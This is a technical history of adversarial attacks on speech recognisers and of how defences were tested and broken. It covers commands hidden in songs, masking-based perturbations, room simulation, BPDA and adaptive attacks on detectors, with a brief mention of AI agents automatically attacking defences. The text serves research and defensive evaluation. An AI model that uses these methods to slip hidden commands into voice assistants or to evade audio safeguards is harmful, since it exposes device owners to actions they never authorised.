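Random noise too faint to affect the transcription of ordinary speech was enough to stop the altered recordings from being transcribed as the chosen phrase. Carlini and Wagner could make versions that withstood such noise by adding about 10 dB more distortion, or versions that withstood MP3 compression by adding about 15 dB more. None worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. They wrote that the attack therefore posed a limited threat in the real world, and predicted that later work would overcome the problem, as earlier work had for images. They also left open whether any defence designed for images would help, and whether one altered recording could fool several recognisers. Later work on commercial systems found that this was rare.

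Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, identified one reason for the fragility. They added less than 0.05 seconds of silence to the start of each of four recordings made with the Carlini and Wagner attack. The transcripts then differed from the target phrase by up to 30 character edits.

The silence disrupts the attack by moving the boundaries between frames. DeepSpeech divides each second of audio, which contains 16,000 samples, into 50 frames, so a new frame starts every 320 samples. If the length of the silence is a multiple of 320 samples, the boundaries fall in the same places in the recording as before. Any other length gives the network frames that the attacker never optimised for. Sound travels about 2.1 centimetres in the time of one sample, so an attacker in a real room would need to know the distance to the microphone to within a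 few centimetres, as well as the exact moment the device starts listening. Dörr and colleagues reduced the problem by shifting the recording by a random amount at each step of the search.

A recogniser can transcribe an ordinary spoken sentence wherever the frames begin. The early attacks found sounds that worked only as one exact input, and a test that feeds files directly to the recogniser cannot show whether a sound would also work when played in a room.

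### Hiding commands in songs

In *CommanderSong* (2018), Yuan, Chen and colleagues worked on playback at the same time as Carlini and Wagner. They hid commands in songs, which people already play aloud and which a video site or radio station can deliver to many devices at once. They targeted Kaldi, an open-source toolkit popular with researchers.

Kaldi's network does not output letters. For each frame it estimates which of several thousand small sound units is the most likely, and a later stage assembles these into words. The team ran a spoken command through Kaldi and noted its sequence of units, $b$. They then altered a song $x$ until its own sequence, $g(x+\delta)$, came close:

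$$\min_\delta \; \lVert g(x+\delta) - b \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| \le l.$$

They also shortened the command's speech sounds, as the 2016 team had done.

The team combined 12 commands with 26 songs to make more than 200 altered songs. When they fed these files directly into Kaldi, it transcribed every word of every command. The changes were 14 to 18.6 dB weaker than the original songs, which is at most about 4% of the songs' power.

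The researchers added random noise to the song during the search so that the altered song would still work despite the imperfections of the loudspeaker and microphone. They played songs containing two of the commands through three loudspeakers in a meeting room, recorded them on an iPhone 1.5 metres away and transcribed the recordings with Kaldi. Success rates ranged from 60% to 96%, depending on the loudspeaker and the command.

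These rates count words, so 96% means that Kaldi transcribed 96% of the words correctly, but it could still have got some of the commands wrong. The songs also needed far more distortion. The original was only 1.3 to 1.7 dB stronger than the change, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a "slightly bigger" perturbation. The change's power had grown from a few per cent of the song's to about 70%.

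None of the 204 people who listened to the songs online recognised a command. In 15% to 28% of answers, depending on the type of music, listeners reported something abnormal about the versions for direct input. For the versions meant for playback, the average was 65%, but 40% blamed the noise on the loudspeaker or something like a radio. Only 2% blamed the song itself, which might be good enough for an attacker. The song seems to help hide the command, because when the team used silence instead of a song, the result sounded much like the spoken command.

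Yuan and colleagues also proposed two defences, but ran only static tests on them.

### Hiding the change from human ears

The size of the largest sample in a change is a poor guide to whether people will hear it. A loud tone can make quieter tones at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking, and MP3 compression saves space by discarding sounds that listeners wouldn't hear. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to decide where to change the recording. At each optimisation step, they scaled the gradient for every frame and frequency by how far the change was below the threshold, so the change grew mainly where the recording would mask it.

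This made it harder to reach the target. In a test on Kaldi with 500 steps, the attack without thresholds had a word error rate of only 1.43% against the target, but the added noise was clearly audible. With thresholds, the error rate rose to 64.29%, even though the team let the change exceed them by 20 dB. The team reduced the error rate to 36.43% by first computing which timing of the target sentence best suited the recording.

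With up to 5,000 steps and a change allowed to exceed the thresholds by 40 dB, the attack produced the exact target in 98 of 100 trials on speech, which is the paper's headline figure. In the least successful setting, with music and no excess allowed, it worked in 91 of 100 trials. Running 500 steps on a ten-second example took less than two minutes on an ordinary processor.

Schönherr and colleagues then asked 22 people to transcribe original and altered sentences over headphones in a soundproofed room. The error rates were 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, and nobody picked up the hidden text. A separate group usually rated the originals higher in side-by-side comparisons. So the change did not affect what people understood, but it was often audible. Like Carlini and Wagner, the team fed the files directly into the recogniser and left playback to future work.

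### Searching over simulated rooms

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) tried to make attacks that were both hard to hear and able to survive playback. They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser trained with a loss other than CTC, so their success showed that targeted attacks did not depend on CTC.

They searched in two stages to make the change hard to hear. In the first, they looked for a small change that produced the target, while limiting the size of the change's largest sample. In the second, they dropped this limit and penalised only the part of the change that rose above the masking threshold. They increased the weight of the penalty while the attack still worked and reduced it when the attack stopped working. All 1,000 examples produced the exact target sentence. On the original recordings, Lingvo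 got only 58.6% of sentences completely right.

The team recruited 80 people for listening tests and also played them examples from the Carlini and Wagner attack.

| Listeners' judgement | Unaltered clip | Carlini and Wagner | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clip contains some noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| The original sounds more natural than this version | – | 82% | 66% |
| The clip is identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

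The first row is the most relevant to someone who hears a clip once and has nothing to compare it with, and the difference in that row between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. The row also shows that two-thirds of listeners heard noise in the 2018 paper's examples, which that paper had left readers to judge by listening.

For playback, the team used a simulator that computes how a room's size, its echo and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone change a sound. If $t$ is the effect of one room and $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution of rooms, the attacker minimises the average loss

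$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\ell\left(f(t(x+\delta)), y\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty < \epsilon,$$

drawing a random room at each step. This technique, expectation over transformation, came from work on images, where researchers had used it to make objects that fool a classifier from many angles.

Qin and colleagues used 1,000 simulated rooms to optimise some of their adversarial examples, then tested 100 clips in 100 other simulated rooms. Examples from the Carlini and Wagner attack never worked in the test rooms, and neither did the team's own quiet examples. The examples optimised over rooms produced the exact target phrase 63% to 65% of the time, depending on how much distortion the team allowed. The recogniser transcribed only 31% of unaltered sentences completely correctly in the same rooms.

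However, every listener heard noise in the examples optimised to work across different rooms. Adding the masking penalty made 81% of them less audible, but the success rate fell to about 50%, and listeners still heard noise in 83% of cases.

The test rooms were new but came from the same simulator as the training rooms, and the tests did not use a loudspeaker. Qin and colleagues acknowledged that their examples did not fully work over the air. In 2018, Yakura and Sakuma played theirs through loudspeakers after optimising over 615 recorded room responses, and reported success rates of 50% to 100%. But Dörr and colleagues point out that these phrases were very short and mostly hidden in music, and Qin and colleagues note one case in which the change was louder than the original. In 2020, Dörr and colleagues concluded that no method yet worked reliably over the air.

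### Why success was easy to check

These attacks had practical limits, but they were useful for testing defences. The attacker chooses a sentence in advance, so a program can score the attack by comparing the recogniser's output with that sentence. A recogniser is very unlikely to output a particular wrong sentence by accident, so even one success is informative.

Distortion is also a number, so a tester can hold it fixed while comparing two defences, or raise it to check that the attack code works. The gradient runs from the transcript back to the individual audio samples, and the loss falls gradually as the attack approaches its target. In one example from Carlini and Wagner, the transcript matched the target phrase only when the loss dropped below 10. A tester who sees the loss stuck at a much higher value knows that the search has stalled and can look for the reason, instead of concluding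 that the recogniser is robust.

Researchers did not always make full use of these advantages. Carlini and Wagner counted sentences transcribed exactly, while Yuan and colleagues counted words. One paper measured distortion as a ratio of peaks, another as a ratio of power and a third as the excess over hearing thresholds, so their figures are hard to compare. No formula could determine whether a victim would notice the sound, and the results of listening tests depended on what researchers asked listeners to do.

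Even so, anyone proposing a defence for speech in 2018 could start testing it with a strong existing attack. The demonstration page for *Audio Adversarial Examples* offered for download the 100 test clips and the code for an attack that had succeeded every time on the undefended recogniser, though the tester still had to adapt the attack to the defence.

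## 2018 to 2020: gradient masking and the speech defence that failed a second test

In February 2018, a month after Carlini and Wagner published their attack on DeepSpeech, they and Anish Athalye showed that a defence can survive a strong attack while the model remains vulnerable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined image-classifier defences that had just passed peer review at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Most of these defences left the adversarial examples in place and only made the gradient useless for finding them.

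### How a defence spoils the gradient

Researchers already called this gradient masking, and knew it mainly from networks that had learned during training to produce misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design makes masking inevitable, whether or not the designers intended it.

One cause of gradient masking is a processing step that has no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. Pixels at 0.66 and 0.67 both become 0.7, so a tiny change has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. A search that follows the gradient then makes no progress, even if a slightly larger change would fool the network. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients shattered.

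Randomly shifting or resizing the picture has a similar effect, because a gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The gradient can also fail when a defence repeats the same calculation many times, feeding each result into the next round. Working backwards through these rounds multiplies many factors together, so the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

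From the outside, a masked gradient looks just like real robustness, because in both cases the attack fails. But masking often produces results that make no sense if the attacks are working properly, and Athalye and colleagues list five of them:

- An attack that takes one step along the gradient beats an attack that takes many.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
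- An attack with no limit on distortion still fails on some inputs.
- Random guessing, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the permitted distortion does not raise the success rate.

### Getting a usable gradient back

To get past a step like rounding, the attacker runs it normally on the way forward and ignores it on the way back. Let $g$ be the awkward step and $f$ the classifier, so that the defended network computes $f(g(x))$. Designers usually want $g$ to leave a normal picture almost unchanged, which means $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can then treat the slope of $g$ as 1:

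$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

This is reasonable for rounding, for example, because a staircase is flat almost everywhere but climbs exactly as fast as a straight line over a longer stretch. Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, so the search needs more steps, but it still succeeds. Where $g$ changes the picture too much for this shortcut, the attacker replaces it with a similar smooth function, but only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues named the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. When they used the substitute on the forward pass too, the attack worked far less well or not at all.

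Thermometer encoding was one of the defences that failed this way. It turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers knew that ordinary gradient descent would not work on these rows, so they wrote a special attack. Under that attack, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network kept 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%.

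The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, worse than adversarial training alone. The designers' own results had already contained a warning sign, because a black-box attack using adversarial examples made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, lower than under their white-box attack.

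For randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. This is expectation over transformation, the technique that later helped Qin and colleagues make sounds for simulated rooms. If $t$ is one random change and $T$ the distribution it comes from, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right],$$

and the attacker estimates the right-hand side from a sample. One of the ICLR defences resized each picture at random and padded it with zeros. Its designers dismissed an attack over a larger set of random patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran it. Even counting an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten, they reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Another defence dropped neurons at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient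 step. Averaging just ten gradients at each step of a longer attack was enough to break it.

Loops need a change of variable. Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits, used a generator $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit. Before classifying a picture, the defence searched for the closest picture the generator could make and classified that instead. Its designers had tried to compute a gradient back through this whole search. With no limit on distortion, their attack fooled the most vulnerable version 30% of the time and the strongest under 5%. Athalye and colleagues searched over $z$ directly, minimising

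$$\lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)).$$

The generator can make any picture found this way, so a perfect version of the defence would leave it unchanged. The attack always succeeded against that idealised version, with 1.46 times the distortion that an undefended network required. The real defence's search was imprecise and slightly altered the attacker's pictures, which made the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and succeeded 45% of the time.

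"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to resist white-box attackers without offering a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and Defense-GAN partially, while staying within the distortion limits set by each defence's designers. The other two defences both used adversarial training and held up, though their accuracy under attack was low. Mądry's network kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs, and the other kept 15% under a tighter distortion limit.

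All of this concerned pictures, but the main tools are general enough to work on sound as well.

### Image defences on sound

In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) asked whether lessons from images transfer to audio. They borrowed four defences that try to remove an adversarial change before the recogniser receives the sound. One rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of a fixed number, such as 256. Another replaces each sample with the median of its neighbourhood. A third lowers the sampling rate from 16,000 to 8,000 per second, then reconstructs the missing samples. The last passes the sound through an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and rebuild it.

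Most of these transformations looked useful in static tests. Yang and colleagues ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The recogniser's word error rate on the altered recordings, measured against the true transcripts, was 102.8% (it can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors). Rounding brought this down to 29.1% and raised the error rate on normal recordings only from 3.05% to 3.5%. After the simpler transformations, Kaldi recognised the hidden command in 4% to 8% of 25 altered songs from *CommanderSong*. Only the autoencoder failed outright. It damaged normal recordings and barely repaired the altered ones, although a similar design had done well on images against attackers who did not know about it.

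The team then attacked the three simpler defences knowing how each worked. Against rounding, they restricted the search to changes that were multiples of 256, which rounding leaves intact. Against the halved sampling rate, they altered only the samples that the defence would keep. Against median smoothing, they sent the gradient back to whichever sample had been the median. The adaptive attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on 50 recordings from each of two collections.

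Yang and colleagues concluded that the weaknesses found on images were very likely to carry over to audio. The success rates support this, but they don't measure how loud the attack had to be, and these defences made it louder. The ordinary attack had a distortion of about −36 dB relative to the recording. Getting past smoothing or the lower sampling rate raised this to between −26 and −21 dB, and getting past rounding raised it to around −10 dB. At that level the change peaks at roughly a third of the recording's own peak, and a listener would have a good chance of noticing it. The rounding figure may be due more to an inefficient attack than to a strong defence, since a sample just below a rounding boundary needs only a small push, not a whole step of 256.

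### Comparing the first half with the whole

The team's own proposal used a property of speech that still pictures lack. The words spoken in the first two seconds of a recording are the same whether or not the rest is played. If the first half of a normal recording is transcribed by itself, the result should match the beginning of the full transcript. There is no reason to expect this match in an altered recording, because the attacker searched for a change that makes the complete recording produce the target, without controlling what the first half would produce by itself.

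The detector works in four steps.

1. Choose a fraction $k$ of the recording, for example one half.
2. Transcribe that first part separately and call the result $S_k$.
3. Transcribe the whole recording and keep an equally long piece from the start of the transcript.
4. Compare the two pieces by word error rate or character error rate, and flag the recording if they differ too much.

In one of the team's examples, the system transcribed a normal recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and the first half of that recording as "then good bye said the raps". After an attack with the target "hey google", it transcribed the whole recording as "hey google" but the first half as "he is". With a longer target, "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", it transcribed the first half as "he goes cancer".

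Yang and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered recording a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With $k$ at one half and word error rate as the measure, the detector scored 0.930 on LibriSpeech and 0.936 on Common Voice. A small neural network trained to tell the two kinds of recording apart scored only 0.645 and 0.712. The detector also caught every altered song from *CommanderSong* that the team tested. It needed little computation and no retraining, and it was based on a sensible idea about speech.

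Yang and colleagues then tested the defence with three adaptive attacks. The first, the segment attack, altered only the opening part of the recording to try to make the full recording transcribe as the target phrase. It worked for 2% of recordings. In one attempt to produce "this is an adversarial example", the full recording was transcribed as "this is an adversarial losin ver" and the first half as "this is a agamsa".

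The concatenation attack altered the two parts of the audio separately and then joined them. In one case, the recogniser transcribed the first part as "this is an" and the second as "adversarial example", as planned. It transcribed the joined audio as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift", which is mostly the original sentence. The team also tried putting the whole target phrase into the first part and silencing the second, but that failed too.

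Yang and colleagues took these failures as evidence that temporal dependency protects the recogniser. A simpler explanation is that the attacks were badly suited to the task. DeepSpeech uses both earlier and later audio to transcribe each moment, so a change tuned for half a recording stops working once the other half is attached. Neither attack optimised the joined recording, which is what the recogniser transcribes.

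The combination attack did. It asked for the target from the whole recording and for the matching part of the target from the opening, in one sum:

$$\min_\delta \; \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \left(\ell(x+\delta,\, t) + \ell((x+\delta)_k,\, t_k)\right).$$

Here $t$ is the target, $t_k$ is its first part, and $(x+\delta)_k$ is the first part of the altered recording. The result depended heavily on whether the attacker and the detector used the same $k$. The areas under the curve below are for a detector that compares by word error rate.

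| Opening parts that the attacker aimed at | Detector uses the first half | Detector picks a random length |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| A random length | 0.880 | 0.873 |

When the attacker and the detector both set $k$ to one half, the detector scored 0.518 by character error rate, little better than guessing. The comparison therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew where the cut would fall, and the defence depended on keeping the cut unpredictable. Yang and colleagues recommended choosing $k$ at random between 0.2 and 0.8 and wrote that this version appeared robust in all cases. In their main summary, this version scored 0.873 and 0.877 on the two collections.

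Those two figures come from an attacker who also chose lengths at random. The right-hand column, most of which is in the appendix, shows that detection by the random version fell each time the attacker covered another length, from 0.889 with one length to 0.734 with five. An attacker covering the range more evenly might have lowered it further. The team correctly noticed that adding lengths made the attack less effective against a detector with a fixed cut, but did not comment on the opposite trend for the random one.

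### The guidelines of 2019

In February 2019, three months before the speech defence appeared at ICLR, Carlini, Athalye, Mądry and colleagues published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The paper explains why any defence needs a threat model and gives a long checklist for avoiding mistakes that had invalidated earlier tests. Many items are small experiments that a tester can run in an afternoon.

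When a defence is random, testers should first fix the randomness at one value and attack that. If the attack still fails, the attack is faulty, and they should repair it before turning the randomness back on. They should also double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the earlier search stopped too soon. Because it is easy to write an attack that never works on anything, testers should try any new attack on a defence known to be broken or one built to be weak. They should score each input by the best of all the attacks tried on it, instead of averaging each attack separately.

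Two items fit the speech defence closely. With no limit on distortion, an attack should always succeed, "even if only by switching the input" for a real example of the target output. For speech, an attacker could replace the recording with someone reading the target sentence, and the two transcripts would agree. Any success rate below 100% therefore points to a fault in the attack, and the useful number to report for such attacks is how much distortion they needed, rather than how often they succeeded.

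The checklist in the guidelines begins with an instruction not to follow it mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues expected some useless defences to pass every item, and noted that some of the strongest known defences, including Mądry's, did not. They also saw no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had considered such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against that attacker. According to the guidelines, the two regretted not making this purpose explicit and discouraged others from citing their paper to justify such tests.

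The advice on inputs other than images was brief. Carlini and colleagues considered audio the most similar to images and language much less similar, a difference that later complicated gradient masking in text models. They also reported that about ten papers proposed defences for every one that re-tested them. Re-testing was slow, and Athalye's team had spent five times longer rebuilding the nine ICLR defences than attacking them.

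### The second test

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-tested the speech detector as one of the thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They chose it because it was the only defence they had seen at the three main machine learning conferences that was not about image classification.

Tramèr and colleagues found little to criticise in the plan of the original tests. Yang and colleagues had tried three adaptive attacks, and the combination attack looked almost exactly like the one Tramèr's team would have written. But the success rate made Tramèr's team "confident that there was some error", because the attack did not always fool the detector even with no limit on distortion.

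They had two guesses about the cause. The combination attack used one weight, $c$, for both of its losses, so the search might have satisfied one and neglected the other. They would have expected a separate weight for each:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 + \lambda_1 \cdot \ell(x+\delta,\, t) + \lambda_2 \cdot \ell((x+\delta)_k,\, t_k).$$

The other possible explanation was a bug in Yang and colleagues' attack code. The Carlini and Wagner attack lowers its distortion limit after each success, and someone adapting the attack can easily break this loop. They had not released their code, so others could not check it for this mistake.

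Tramèr and colleagues rebuilt the attack, starting with a single weight and intending to add another only if they had to. They never had to. Their loss was

$$L(x') = \ell(f(x'),\, t) + \ell(f(x'_{\text{pre}}),\, t_{\text{pre}}),$$

where $x'$ is the altered recording, $x'_{\text{pre}}$ is its opening part and $f$ is the recogniser. The important detail is $t_{\text{pre}}$. They counted how many characters the recogniser currently produced for the opening part and took that many characters from the start of the target.

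The attacker takes the words for the opening from the target because the current full transcript, which the detector uses for its comparison, is still wrong early in the search. Suppose the target is "hey google" and the full recording so far is transcribed as "then google". Matching the opening to that transcript would push the sound towards "then", while the other half of the loss pushes it back towards "hey". Using the target for both halves removes this conflict, and the attacker already knows that the full transcript will end up matching the target.

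To deal with the random cut, they ran the attack on the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at once, hoping it would also work for the lengths in between, which it did. The search lowered the distortion limit only when the full transcript matched the target and the transcript of every opening part agreed exactly with the start of the full one.

This attack produced the target phrase and fooled the random version of the detector on every recording. Since success was guaranteed, distortion is the figure that counts. On the undefended recogniser, half of the attacks needed a largest change of 41 or less, where samples span a range of 65,536 values. With the detector in place, the median rose to 46. The defence therefore cost the attacker

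$$20 \log_{10}\left(\frac{46}{41}\right) \approx 1.0 \text{ dB}.$$

Carlini and Wagner had needed about 10 dB of extra distortion to make their recordings survive faint random noise. Yang and colleagues' own attacks on smoothing and the lower sampling rate, which they had dismissed as defences, needed 10 to 15 dB. The two teams used different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but the defence that seemed to resist adaptive attacks probably took the least extra distortion to get past.

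Nobody established what went wrong in the first test. The objective that Yang and colleagues wrote down also tries to make the opening of the recording transcribe as part of the target, and a single weight turned out to be enough, so the cause may have been a bug, a setting, or the way they lowered the limit. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that small differences in how an attack is written can decide whether it works, and that randomness seldom helps a defence without a principled reason for it. Here the defender hid the exact value of $k$ but had to cut the recording somewhere, and three lengths covered all the places that mattered.

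### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

The other twelve defences were for images, and the results were similar. Nearly all the designers had run adaptive attacks, but better adaptive attacks weakened all thirteen defences. Some networks' accuracy under attack dropped to zero, others' dropped to the level of a network without the defence, and a few networks kept some of their robustness. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results, and the other did not reply.

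Tramèr and colleagues described how they attacked each defence, including their wrong guesses, because earlier papers had shown only the finished attack and readers had copied it without learning how to devise one. The main theme of their lessons is to keep attacks simple, so that the tester can find out why one fails. The most complicated attack they came across targeted a detector that accepted an input only if its label stayed the same under random noise and a few steps of an attack could change that label. The detector's designers had built this attack by adding four losses together, one for the label and three for the two checks.

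Tramèr and colleagues noticed that, at one setting in the original results, attacks using two standard losses succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, although such losses normally give almost the same result. The code had omitted a routine step that fixes the size of each move. For their own attack, they made one high-confidence adversarial example, then searched along the line between it and the original picture for a point that passed both checks. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on small colour photographs to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered pictures.

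Another theme is that the loss should measure what the attacker needs. One defence used a separate detector for each type of object. Its designers tested it with an attack that raised the scores of all the wrong detectors together, which wasted part of the permitted distortion because the attacker only had to satisfy one. Tramèr and colleagues aimed at each wrong label in turn, kept the best result, and cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. They had most expected this defence to survive, and the network did keep some robustness.

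Testers should also work out which parts of a defence provide the protection, then attack the whole defence or something close to it. ME-Net, a defence that randomly deleted many of a picture's pixels and then reconstructed the picture, was first tested with only one of two relevant techniques from the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients. Its designers used BPDA to get through the reconstruction, but they restarted the attack several times instead of averaging over the random choice of pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at each step, accuracy fell from 35% to 15%.

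The same weakness can damage a network during training. ME-Net with adversarial training kept only 32% accuracy, while adversarial training without ME-Net achieves 40% or more. The attack used to make the training examples had been too weak, so the network had learned to resist the wrong examples. The remaining theme is to try other search methods when the gradient is poor, such as attacks that use only the network's scores or its final answer.

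Tramèr and colleagues broke their own rules when it was convenient. Against a defence in which three networks vote, they attacked the average of the three outputs, though they knew that the average is not quite what decides the vote. The attack still cut accuracy to 1.5%. They warned readers not to reuse their attacks as templates, since for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. By 2020, image researchers had accepted that a defence needs an adaptive test. According to Nasr and colleagues, tests of language model defences were often still not adaptive in 2025. But people could meet the requirement for an adaptive test without trying very hard to break their own work. The guidelines had asked for an attacker who would spend whatever time it took, and a designer with a conference deadline rarely has much reason to spend that time.

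Tramèr and colleagues insisted that no automated tool could replace a person in testing defences. AutoAttack, the best such tool at the time, had been tried on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. Later work has weakened their claim. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had a language model agent attack defences. It broke 75% of those written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. *Claudini* (2026) described agents that invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposed automated research of this kind as the minimum test for any new defence.

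### Speech defences after the re-test

Speech researchers were slow to adopt the 2019 guidelines for testing defences. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) wrote in *WaveGuard* that nobody had applied them to audio and that many speech defences still lacked a thorough adaptive test. Their own detector transforms a recording, transcribes both versions and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ. They attacked it with full knowledge of its workings, known as a white-box setting. Versions that used simple filtering or compression held up less well than those that reduced the sound to features based on human hearing and rebuilt it from them. They concluded that the best versions were robust even in this setting. Like Yang and colleagues, they were testing their own defence, though they did so more carefully.

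*DistriBlock* (2023) detects altered recordings from the probabilities that a recogniser gives to each possible symbol. The paper also tested the detector against attacks designed to evade it. The detector still caught some of the resulting recordings, and the others were so noisy that a simple filter exposed them. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) confirmed the earlier finding that smoothing, lower sampling rates and filters are weak defences. Networks protected in these ways kept at most 4% accuracy under adaptive white-box attacks.

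Researchers kept using the broken detector as a benchmark. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) lists temporal dependency among several "state-of-the-art defense methods" and reports that its attack got past the detector with $k$ at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. This was weak evidence that the attack was strong, because the re-test had broken the detector four years earlier. The 2019 checklist also advises researchers to make sure that nobody has broken earlier work before they compare against it.

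## 2019 to 2023: what attacks on real speech systems added

By 2019, an attacker with a recogniser's weights could make it output almost any sentence, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft kept their weights secret. Hadi Abdullah and colleagues at the University of Florida therefore attacked the signal processing that comes before the model. This processing varies much less than the model does from one recogniser to the next. Image classifiers have little like it, since they usually take in raw pixels.

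### Many sounds with the same features

In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) tried to make sounds that a recogniser obeys and people take for noise, which was also the aim of the hidden voice commands of 2016. They started from the Fourier transform, which returns a complex number $a+bi$ for each frequency. The usual feature extraction keeps only the magnitude, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. Many pairs of $a$ and $b$ have the same magnitude, so many different sounds give the model nearly the same features.

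Their most successful method cuts a spoken command into windows a few milliseconds long and reverses each one. Reversing a stretch of sound leaves the magnitudes unchanged:

$$\left|\mathcal{F}\{x(-t)\}\right| = \left|\mathcal{F}\{x(t)\}\right|.$$

The recogniser still gets roughly the right features, but the jumps between windows make the speech sound like noise. Three other methods randomise the phases, speed up the command, or add loud high tones that the recogniser filters out.

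The attacker needs to know almost nothing about the model. Shorter windows make the command sound worse, but no recogniser transcribed commands made with windows under one millisecond. If one length worked, all longer ones did too, so the attacker can start at one millisecond and lengthen the window in small steps until the recogniser responds. This took fewer than ten queries on the commercial services, whereas the white-box command of 2016 had taken 32 hours to make.

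The team tested ten speech recognisers and two systems that identify speakers. Seven of the 12 were commercial, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. For every phrase they tried on a system, they found a distorted version that it accepted. The paper reports this as a success rate of 100%, although many other versions failed. They then played the most distorted working version of each of four commands through a loudspeaker 30 centimetres from a microphone. Five commercial recognisers transcribed 16 of the 20 recordings perfectly.

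Abdullah and colleagues did not run a listening test. They argued from research on hearing that people would not understand the sounds, and said a small study of their own would be "redundant and prone to error". But the 2016 team had also been sure that nobody could make out their "Call 911", and 94% of listeners understood it. Abdullah and colleagues' paper gives good evidence that the sounds work on recognisers, but much weaker evidence that people cannot understand them.

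### Speech that people understand and recognisers do not

The Florida group's next attack, in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, reversed the aim. The attacker is a caller who wants the person at the other end to understand the call while automated surveillance fails to transcribe it correctly, and any error is enough. The title comes from a recogniser that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

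1. Split the recording into components, for example with a Fourier transform.
2. Delete every component weaker than some threshold.
3. Rebuild the sound and send it to the recogniser.
4. If the transcript is still correct, raise the threshold. If it is wrong, lower the threshold to preserve more of the sound.

The attacker halves the range of possible thresholds with each query, so the search takes at most 15 queries. The attack works because recognisers have learned to depend on faint components that listeners hardly notice. Adding white noise did much worse: it fooled Google's recogniser on 35 of 100 recorded words and made the audio sound terrible.

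The team altered recordings of 1,000 common English words and tested five recognisers, including two from Google and one from Facebook. Each got at least 85% of the words wrong at distortion levels where the team considered the words still comprehensible. The team also altered whole sentences, and Facebook's recogniser transcribed "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" as "nope". Damaging one speech sound in a sentence could also spoil the words after it, because recognisers use earlier words as context.

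This time the group did test listeners, phoning 61 people and asking them to transcribe a partly altered conversation. Average accuracy was 98% on the normal parts and 90% on the altered ones. The paper reports no significant difference, but it used a strict threshold of 0.01. The p-value was 0.024, which would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. People understood most of the altered speech, though probably a little less than the normal speech.

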